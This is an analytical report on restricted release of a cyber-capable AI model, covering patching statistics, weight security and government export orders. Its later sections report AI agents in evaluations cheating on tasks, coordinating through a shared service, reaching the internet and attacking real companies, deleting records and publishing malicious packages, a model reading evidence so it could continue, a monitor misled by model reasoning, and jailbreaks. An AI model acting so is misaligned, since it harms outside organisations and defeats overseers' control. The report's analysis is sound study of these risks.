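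A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much weaker the trailing model is. AISI measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November estimate. If progress is steady and the length doubles every *d* months, a model that trails by *L* months can handle tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). For a six-month lag, the factor is about 1.7 with the older doubling time and 2.4 with the newer one. Open-weight models could therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grew.

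Faster progress does not help defenders with old software, however. A hospital that hasn't fixed the flaws Mythos Preview could exploit in April is in danger as soon as a downloadable model reaches that level, even if the best American models are far stronger by then. The hospital's time to fix those flaws began in April, and later models do not extend it. That time would end early if someone stole a strong model or found a reliable jailbreak for one.

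### A comparison that would settle it

No published test yet compares open and closed models under the conditions that matter most. A decisive test would use flaws discovered after all the models were trained, so that none could have seen the answers. Each model would have the best harness experts could build for it, the same budget, and no safeguards. The models would attack networks whose defenders were monitoring alarms and could respond.

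Testers could measure how long the lead lasts by giving Mythos Preview a test and repeating it with every new open-weight model until one matches the result. A match before June 2027 would mean that Anthropic's forecast was about right or too long. If none had matched it by then, critics of restricted release would have to accept that defenders had more than a year.

Evidence from a real attack could answer the question sooner. If investigators showed that criminals had used a downloaded model to find and exploit a zero-day in a well-defended company's systems, at least some defenders would have lost their head start, whatever the benchmark results. The absence of such a case is weaker evidence, because investigators can seldom tell from a finished exploit which model wrote it.

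## Does restricted release get software fixed in time?

The case for restricted release depends on how many flaws defenders can find, fix and remove from users' machines before Anthropic's competitors match Mythos. In June the company expected that to take six to twelve months. The best evidence about large companies, a statistical study of Project Glasswing, is much more encouraging than the best evidence about open-source software, Anthropic's public record of its reports.

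### Thirteen firms with Mythos and 267 without

Mosk counted the vulnerabilities that two groups of firms published each month from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. The first group was Anthropic, the eleven launch partners, and IBM, which joined in May. The second was 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could get Mythos. American firms outside the scheme would be a less reliable comparison, because some may have joined it in June.

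The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the growth at the Glasswing firms and subtracts the growth at the Chinese firms over the same months. What remains is the effect of access, provided that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. In simplified form, the equation is:

log(1 + *N*) = the firm's usual level + the month's general level + *β* × access

Here *N* is the number of flaws a firm published in a month, and access is 1 for a Glasswing firm that has the model and 0 otherwise. Adding 1 to *N* keeps months without flaws in the calculation, since zero has no logarithm. Mosk estimated *β* at 0.784. Because *e*^0.784 is about 2.2, firms with access published more than twice as many flaws as they would have if their counts had grown like those of the Chinese firms. Each had averaged 29 flaws a month before the launch, so that is about 36 extra flaws per firm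 per month.

A rise in published flaws is usually a good sign, because firms tend to publish a flaw together with its fix. Flaws that allow serious damage rose about two and a half times, so the increase was not just in trivial ones. The extra flaws also don't seem to be old reports that firms had held back, because the median time between reserving a number for a flaw in the international register and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

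Mosk also checked whether the extra work had slowed repairs. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reported each flaw and when the vendor shipped a fix. Its data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. However, they cover only flaws that vendors have fixed and disclosed, so a firm with an undisclosed backlog of thousands of flaws could still look fast.

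### How much of the rise came from Mythos

Anthropic chose strong firms. The method compares each firm with its own past, so a lasting advantage, such as a large security team, does not distort the estimate. But strong firms might have improved faster than others in 2026 anyway, with other AI tools and bigger budgets.

Several checks suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The two groups did not diverge in the months before the launch partners got early access in March. When Mosk tested the data as if the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared. Giving the Glasswing firms their own growth trend lowered the estimate only to 0.687, and no single firm was responsible for the result.

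Other comparisons reduce the effect much more:

| Comparison | Estimated rise in published flaws |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | about 120% |
| The 27 largest or best-known Chinese technology firms | about 90% |
| All Chinese firms, with access to Opus 4.6 counted separately | about 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | about 40%, weakly significant |

Opus 4.6 matters because Anthropic released it publicly in February and Chinese firms could not use it either. The last estimate may be too low because it covers only the first two months after the launch, when the effect relative to the Chinese firms was also smaller. Some of the 26 may even have had access to Mythos, since Anthropic did not name the 40 or so other organisations it admitted in April.

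The case of Oracle, one of the 26, shows how hard it is to isolate the model's effect. Oracle published 28 flaws per month before the launch, 67 per month in April and May, and 719 per month from June to September, a steeper rise than Microsoft's. Either Oracle had Mythos and belongs in the other group, or a large vendor can multiply the number of flaws it publishes without the model.

The number of published flaws credited to the average Glasswing firm's own staff rose from 4 a month to 32, which is the best sign that Mythos itself mattered. But the number credited to outsiders rose from 18 to 54, a larger increase in absolute terms, and most outsiders probably had only public models. Mosk found that the outside increase came mainly from people with no credited finds in 2024.

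Selection could therefore explain a good part of the result, but not all of it. The doubling measures the advantage of a large American firm with Mythos, usage credits and Anthropic's public models over a Chinese firm with none of them. A rise of about 50% is a safer estimate of what Mythos Preview added.

### What the counts of flaws measure

People who argue about Glasswing often cite three numbers, and each refers to a different set of flaws.

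The figure of 271 Firefox flaws is Mozilla's own, which Anthropic repeated in its update of 22 May. It covers only fixed flaws, so it doesn't show how many remained unfixed. Mozilla also controls its code and releases, so it could act faster than most software makers.

The same Anthropic update reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare alone had found 400, along with 1,600 less serious bugs. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

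Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, calculated around the start of September that about 10 per cent of the findings from Anthropic's own scan of open-source projects had been disclosed and under 1 per cent fixed (Garrity 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). His total of 26,153 findings excludes the partners' 10,000, so his percentages don't show how many of the partners' flaws had been fixed.

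Most of the 26,153 were also unchecked. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the total counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude found, of any severity. "Disclosed" here mostly means that Anthropic had told the maintainer in private. Garrity took his figure of 202 fixes from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings. The company's dashboard showed 421 fixes at the time, which would be 1.6 per cent of the total, and he could not reconcile the two figures.

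It is fairer to ask what share of the flaws reported to maintainers they have patched. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the dashboard's first figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
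| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month over this period, while the number of reports grew by about 650 a month. The backlog tripled even though the patched share doubled. This count somewhat overstates the backlog, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check and some will be false alarms. Anthropic may also miss fixes that maintainers don't announce.

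### From a suspected flaw to an updated machine

Suppose Claude finds that an open-source image library crashes when it opens a malformed picture. A hospital's records program uses that library to display scans. Five steps have to be completed before the hospital is safe from this flaw.

The first is validation, in which one of six outside security firms reproduces the crash, decides whether an attacker could use it and rates its severity. By November these firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 findings and confirmed 94 per cent of those. That rate is somewhat inflated because Anthropic's count of confirmed findings includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer may never fix.

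The next step is to report the bug to the maintainer. By November, Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports through the security firms, although the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says many real bugs remain unreported because of a lack of capacity. Delay is risky because other people are searching too. Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them, and an attacker could have found them just as easily.

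The maintainer must then write the fix and make sure ordinary pictures still open. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Several maintainers told the company they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

A finished fix doesn't protect users until it is released. Microsoft publishes most fixes once a month and Oracle once a quarter. Microsoft's July update fixed a record 622 flaws, and the company credited AI discovery for the surge, according to The Next Web. The hospital has to wait for the corrected library to be released, and then for its records vendor to release a version of its own program that includes it.

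Finally, the hospital must install the new version, perhaps at night, when doctors can best do without the records. Patients are protected only after this step. Anthropic warns that "patched" on its dashboard does not mean that users have installed the patch, and Mosk did not observe installation either.

### Volunteer maintainers and the OSS Scanner

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster than open-source projects, which usually depend on volunteers who may have a few hours a week and no duty to spend them on security. Anthropic says customers of Claude Security used a public model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

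These volunteers also get reports from other people with capable models. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes people who point a model at some code and forward whatever comes out. The foundation got better results from Mythos-based scans of two of its own projects, which it found specific and detailed enough to be useful. With a good report, the maintainer doesn't have to work out what is wrong, but still needs time to fix it.

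It is also hard to decide what to repair first, because a volunteer who trusted Claude's severity ratings would treat nearly everything as urgent. Garrity reports that, among findings both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

Funding can give maintainers some of the time they lack. In March the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies to help maintainers sort the reports and fix the flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. A month later Anthropic promised eight times as much in credits for Mythos Preview. Partners can use the credits to write patches as well as find flaws, and Anthropic said in June that many did. But someone who knows the program still has to check patches written by a model.

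On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects for free if they qualify and ask to join. It borrows its entry criteria from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has tested important open-source projects continuously since 2016. Claude's reports go to the maintainers without human review. Anthropic argues that Claude's reports, mostly poor at the start of the year, are now good enough to send unreviewed.

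The scanner removes the queue at the security firms by having maintainers validate the reports themselves. That is reasonable for a project that has asked for the reports and has people to read them. But it does little to speed up the later steps, so a project that already has 50 unrepaired flaws would learn about the next 50 sooner and might not fix any of them faster.

### A worked example with 10,000 flaws

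Suppose, for illustration, that defenders know of 10,000 serious flaws when their head start begins, fix *f* of them each month and find no more. After *t* months, 10,000 − *f* × *t* flaws remain. Defenders would have to fix about 1,667 a month to finish in six months, or about 833 a month to finish in twelve.

| Fixes per month | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months | Speed needed to finish in 6 months | Speed needed to finish in 12 months |
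|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,400 | 8,800 | 16.7 times as fast | 8.3 times as fast |
| 500 | 7,000 | 4,000 | 3.3 times as fast | 1.7 times as fast |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 1.7 times as fast | Fast enough |

A rate of 100 a month is about how fast open-source maintainers handled Anthropic's reports between May and November. A rate of 500 a month is close to Mosk's main estimate for the 13 Glasswing firms, which is that together they published about 470 extra flaws a month.

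In practice defenders keep finding flaws. If they find 300 more each month and fix 500, the total falls by only 200 a month, and 8,800 remain after six months. Customers also take time to install fixes. If they need two months, vendors must release every fix by the end of the fourth month to protect them by the end of the sixth. That requires 2,500 fixes a month, five times the middle rate in the table.

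Defenders do not have to fix every flaw, however. If attackers could do serious damage with only 1,000 of them, defenders who started with those 1,000 and fixed 500 a month would fix them all in two months. Restricted release can therefore succeed with most flaws still open, as long as defenders know which ones are dangerous. In September, Claude's severity ratings were not yet good enough for defenders to pick those out.

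### How a patch helps attackers

Fixing flaws faster increases the risk to organisations that install updates slowly, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. For example, if a corrected image library rejects pictures above a certain width, attackers can give the old version a wider picture and try to turn any resulting crash into an exploit. A model good at writing exploits for known flaws can do much of this work. With open-source software, the change may be visible in the public code before users can download the corrected version.

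Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch comes out before it publishes the technical details of the flaw. This gives users time to install the patch, but an attacker who can work out the flaw from the patch doesn't need the details. The policy is also unclear, because in another passage, which Garrity (2026) points to in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Anthropic promises details after 90 days or when a patch comes out, whichever is earlier.

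So far, the extra disclosures have not led to a visible increase in attacks. The Glasswing firms' total disclosures rose by at least two thirds after the launch, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but, with numbers this small, not a moderate change. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026 and found that attackers had used 14 of them, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

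There is also no evidence yet that Glasswing has deprived attackers of vulnerabilities they could exploit. If it had, they should be using fewer zero-days against these firms, but Mosk found no decline. It may be too early to expect one, since attackers had probably prepared most of those zero-days before April.

The calm may not last, because attackers are getting faster. Joos reports that for half of the flaws they exploit, the first confirmed attack now comes within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 a year earlier. All this evidence also comes from months when few attackers had a model as good as Mythos. If such a model becomes downloadable while thousands of patches are public but not installed, attackers will have both a list of flaws and a tool for exploiting them. Developers could reduce this danger by using part of the head start to help customers install fixes.

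### The promised report and the missing data

Anthropic's promised 90-day report on the vulnerabilities fixed was due by 6 July. In May, halfway through the 90 days, the company said that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported. But it gave no total for the partners' own fixes, which would have been the best evidence of whether the scheme was working. The public ledger was then not updated until late August.

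That silence made outsiders suspicious. In August the podcast Open Source Security (2026) asked why Glasswing's findings, which should have been coming out by then, had not appeared in public data. VulnCheck could link only 126 published flaws to the project. Mosk's much larger figures are consistent with this count, because he included every flaw the firms published, whoever found it, and firms credit their own teams for only a fraction of what they find.

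Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing, for each group of partners, how many flaws they confirmed, when they released the fixes, and what share of customers had installed them after 30 and 90 days. Many vendors of self-updating software can already estimate the share of customers who have installed a fix. If Anthropic also named its partners and gave the dates they got access, researchers could compare firms admitted in April with similar firms admitted in June. Choosing at random which equally qualified applicants get access first would make the comparison more reliable, because selection could no longer explain a difference between the groups.

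The most direct test of whether software was fixed in time will be possible once a downloadable model matches Mythos Preview. Testers could use that model to find flaws in the April 2026 versions of widely used programs, then check how many of the dangerous ones remain in the versions that hospitals, banks and power companies run. The fewer that remain, the better defenders used the time that restricted release gave them.

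## Can the holders prevent theft, misuse and escape?

Restricted release gives defenders time to make repairs only while the model stays with the people chosen to use it. Outsiders may get into an approved account, or a customer may lie about what they are doing. A state may steal the weights, the files of parameters that make up the model. The model may also break into real companies' systems while its developer is testing it. Since 2025, AI developers' incident reports have described all of these except theft of the weights.

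### Outsiders in a vendor's account

A small group from a private online forum began using Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg revealed this two weeks later, after seeing screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group also used information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

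Anthropic said it had no evidence that the group had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment, according to The Next Web. A bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC (2026), says Anthropic reported closing off the access. The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks, so there is no known harm.

The delay in detection is more worrying than the harm. Only about 50 organisations had access to the model, yet Anthropic said it was "investigating a report", which suggests that it had not detected the group on its own. These users showed a journalist what they had, but a foreign intelligence service would have kept quiet and might have had the model for much longer than two weeks.

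### Customers who lie about their work

The operators of the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 used one of Anthropic's public models for most of the tactical work, and they needed no stolen login to do it. They told the model that they were doing defensive security tests, and stepped in at only a few decision points. The roughly thirty targets were in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic detected the campaign in September, attributed it with high confidence to a state-sponsored group and disclosed it on 13 November.

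Anthropic itself found the campaign, which is an argument for hosted models, since nobody could have monitored a downloaded one. But the group had already broken into a few of its targets by then, and the public heard about the campaign only two months after Anthropic found it.

Vetting makes the same lie harder to tell, because the group would need a registered organisation, an administrator with a photo ID and, for the more permissive tiers, qualified testers. A criminal gang may well fail these checks, but an intelligence service can set up a real company and employ real testers. Once approved for Red Team Access, the company would face few filters, because Anthropic loosens them so that honest testers can work. Anthropic would then have to notice from the account's activity that the network under attack did not belong to a client.

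### Theft of the weights

Because a developer cannot cut off access to stolen weights, it has to prevent the theft. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt |
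| 3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders |
| 4 | The ordinary operations of the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND thought that reaching the top level of security would take years of investment and help from national security agencies. Anthropic did not aim for that level when it tightened its security in May 2025. Its policy then aimed to protect against criminals and most insiders, but not against states that targeted the company specifically.

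Mythos made that gap more serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says the model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. In early April, the company put security ahead of other work, including some research, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, made its internal services verify one another, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. The post does not place these defences on RAND's scale or promise that they would stop an attack by a state.

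Limiting outgoing traffic gives a company more time to notice a theft, because model weights are large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights fill about 2.8 terabytes. A thief would need almost two days to copy them out at one gigabyte a minute, and nearly four months at one gigabyte an hour.

From 13 to 19 July, OpenAI models that were supposed to be confined to a test attacked the company's internal networks and eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The incident shows that a skilled intruder could operate inside OpenAI for six days before an alarm led anyone to investigate. It isn't evidence that anyone could have taken the weights, because the cluster supported the virtual machines used in research. OpenAI has since tightened access to weights.

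Weights also lose value with age. A state that stole Mythos Preview in April would have got a tool with no open-weight equivalent. The same theft a year later might give it little more than the best open-weight model could. Developers therefore need their strongest security in the months just after they finish training a model, when they are also testing it with its safeguards off.

### How tests reached real companies

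Developers remove a model's safeguards before a hacking test because they want to know the most it can do. To contain the model, they rely on a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that should keep it from reaching real systems.

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the set of 898 known flaws, in sandboxes. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these were impossible. Agents, which are copies of a model working on their own with software tools, looked for ways to cheat on the tasks they could not solve. They found that a shared internal service let them leave notes for one another and reach the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

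The agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. Most already had the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring software would also check how they had got them. The attack therefore did not raise their scores.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to the police and told the public on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

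OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. One of its teams saw an agent reach the internet in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to the same kind of activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. They repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI did not link its models to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July.

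Its disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its models got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake at Irregular, the outside testing company, had left the connection open, so they reached the internet without breaking out of anything.

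In one case, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used a login from one of them to get into a security company's database. In a third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the company was real. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its report.

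A fourth case came to light in August, when Anthropic was collecting transcripts for the research group METR. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August and blamed a mistake by Irregular. Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had reported, not an escape from a sandbox, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). AISI, a government institute, says in its *Incident Report* that it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July. Agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5.

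| Who ran the test | When it happened | Who found it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face within days; OpenAI identified its own models on 20 July | Stolen credentials, private code and some private data |
| Anthropic | January, and from April to July | Anthropic, in July and August | Stolen data and logins, deleted records |
| Meta | Before August | Meta disclosed it on 5 August | The model reportedly altered a company's internal systems |
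| AISI | 25 to 28 July | AISI's security team, on 28 July | None known; the attempts failed, as Willison (2026) notes |

AISI took three days to notice, while one of Anthropic's cases went unnoticed for about seven months. AISI was monitoring traffic leaving its systems. Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of transcripts after its tests, and it monitored the outside testers' systems least.

### Wayward models or careless operators

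Much of the press reported that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski object that this phrase hides human failures. People chose to disable the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, the models followed their operators' instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and nobody had enforced any limits.

Several findings support them. OpenAI did not run its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning on these tests, and later found that the monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a separate test, the software and instructions that OpenAI uses for ordinary customers made its model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden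 to do there.

In July Anthropic also called its incidents "closer to" an operational failure than a failure of the model, reasoning that its models had been told they were in a simulation and had believed it. After a longer investigation, the company withdrew that explanation and said it had relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

The most important evidence came from rerunning the Mythos 5 case. Researchers restarted the model partway through and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it continued the attack about as often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw single pieces of the original evidence without the rest of the transcript, were much more likely to judge that the evidence came from a real system.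 Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and called the model's conduct reckless.

The agents at OpenAI had even less excuse. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO". Others saw the same message board and refused to take part. The researchers had only six days at OpenAI, the company set the scope of their work, and they had to rely on error-prone AI agents for much of the reading, so their exact counts may be wrong. But OpenAI's own report quotes agents expressing the same doubts before they carried on.

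The two explanations overlap, because the companies also trained the models. OpenAI found that complicated cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Anthropic tested the connection by training a model on 80 exercises in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than Anthropic's public models. A model's misbehavior can therefore result from careless training, before careless testing allows it to escape.

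So Woodward and Rogoyski are right to hold the operators responsible, but a good sandbox would solve only part of the problem. Newer models seem to behave better but still aren't safe. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models said each time that they thought they were in a simulation, so nobody knows how they would act on the real internet.

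### Rules for models that nobody has released

Most of the access controls in this dispute take effect when a developer gives a model to someone else. OpenAI intended the model that led the attack on Hugging Face only for internal research, so neither a list of approved customers nor a licence to release would have stopped the attack. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote in an August letter to Meta that the incidents showed the risks of using unreleased models internally, particularly with reduced safeguards.

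The right rule on internal use depends on the cause. If operators were only careless, a law could require them to seal their test environments and have someone inspect the seals. If the models also tend to misbehave, developers need to test a model's behavior before their own staff use it widely, and someone must have the power to stop a run. Monitoring alone may not be enough. Anthropic ran new monitors on the old transcripts and found that one type would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated. Anthropic's other safeguards would have blocked the attack.

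In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The practices cover agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine an operator's rules or safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov. Under the practices, developers should prepare for incidents, watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour, confirm that agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notify the government.

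If OpenAI had followed the advice on containment, it would have had to confirm on 7 July that its agents could no longer reach the internet. It might have discovered that they still could, and Hugging Face might have been spared. But the June alert shows that following a list of practices may not be enough. OpenAI detected the activity that day, and its responders understood much of what was happening. The staff on call then judged that the test could continue, and no outsider could overrule them.

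OpenAI has since changed its rule so that, for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep tests off the internet by default, check the sandbox before every test, and make sure each task can be solved. It also asks them to write limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements about the environment, which may be untrue.

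These steps would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular, where the connection was open. They are less likely to prevent a repeat of OpenAI's case, in which the agents used flaws that nobody knew about. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has agreed to one, initially for eight weeks, with access to its staff and transcripts.

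### Fewer leaks or a richer target

Supporters of restriction argue that a model's weights are safer with three companies than with fifty. Suppose each holder has a 1 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* holders loses them that year is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 3 per cent with three holders, 40 per cent with 50, and 87 per cent with 200.

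Model weights are almost certainly safer with fewer holders. Attackers will surely concentrate on the few companies that have them, but three holders are as risky as fifty only if that concentration raises the yearly risk for each from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. An intelligence service facing fifty holders could also choose the one with the worst security.

The sum assumes that the holders fail independently, but the summer's incidents suggest that they may not. A mistake by one testing company, Irregular, exposed outsiders to both Anthropic's and Meta's models. Irregular also tests models for OpenAI. When a few developers share a few testers and cloud providers, a thief or a careless engineer at one supplier can affect several of them.

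Accounts need a different calculation because the developer can close them. With 200 approved organisations, somebody will almost certainly misuse a login eventually, so the speed of detection matters most. If Anthropic had closed the forum group's access within an hour, the leak would hardly have mattered. Even fifty users are too many for a developer that takes two weeks to detect misuse, but one that can detect it within an hour could safely admit many more defenders.

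A thief could also steal Anthropic's list of unpatched open-source flaws, or the reports collected by Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse. The thief would then have many of the results of Mythos' work and could use them without any model. Each repaired flaw makes such a list less valuable, so slow patching adds to the danger of keeping so many findings in one place.

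## How has the US government used its power, and was it lawful?

Even a developer that guards its model well against thieves can lose control of it to its own government. This happened to Anthropic in June 2026, when a Commerce Department export order took its two newest models off the market. Two weeks later, at the White House's request, OpenAI released a new model only to customers that officials had approved. Congress had passed no law on when officials may hold back an AI model, so it is unclear whether they had the power to do either.

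### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By June, Anthropic and the government were already in court over a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's models since 2024, and by January 2026 the company's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon wanted a clause permitting all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those two as well. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the model without restrictions.

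Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbade defence contractors to do any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memo, which an official wrote after two of them. The government's lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also thought that Hegseth's two threats undermined each other, because one implied that Anthropic was a saboteur and the other that it was essential to national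 security.

A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a separate designation, made under a different statute. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but considered only what the company does, which includes building restrictions into its models. Both rulings stand, so defence contractors must still keep Anthropic's products out of work covered by the second designation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026).

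National Law Review suggests that the appeals court's reasoning may apply to other American suppliers whose restrictions get in the way of what the government wants to do. If the Pentagon wanted exploits and a developer's filters blocked them, officials might call that developer a supply-chain risk too. But a designation affects only government work, so officials needed another law to take a model away from the public.

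### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government the date several times and nobody had objected. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

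Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to the company's side, they gave it 90 minutes to take down both models. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and risked civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

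A foreign person here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, a definition that covered some of Anthropic's own engineers. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off Fable for everyone.

The government restored access in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but only for Mythos 5. Operators of critical infrastructure got back Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, while the public still lacked the heavily filtered Fable. In return, Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", as Lutnick put it in the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he dropped the licence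 requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, gave the government's account on X. He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak of the filters that separate Fable from Mythos's hacking skill. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused", according to New Kerala (2026). Sacks thought it absurd that Anthropic would call such a jailbreak minor after promoting Mythos as a dangerous cyber tool. According to Tom's Hardware, he said officials had imposed the control reluctantly and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

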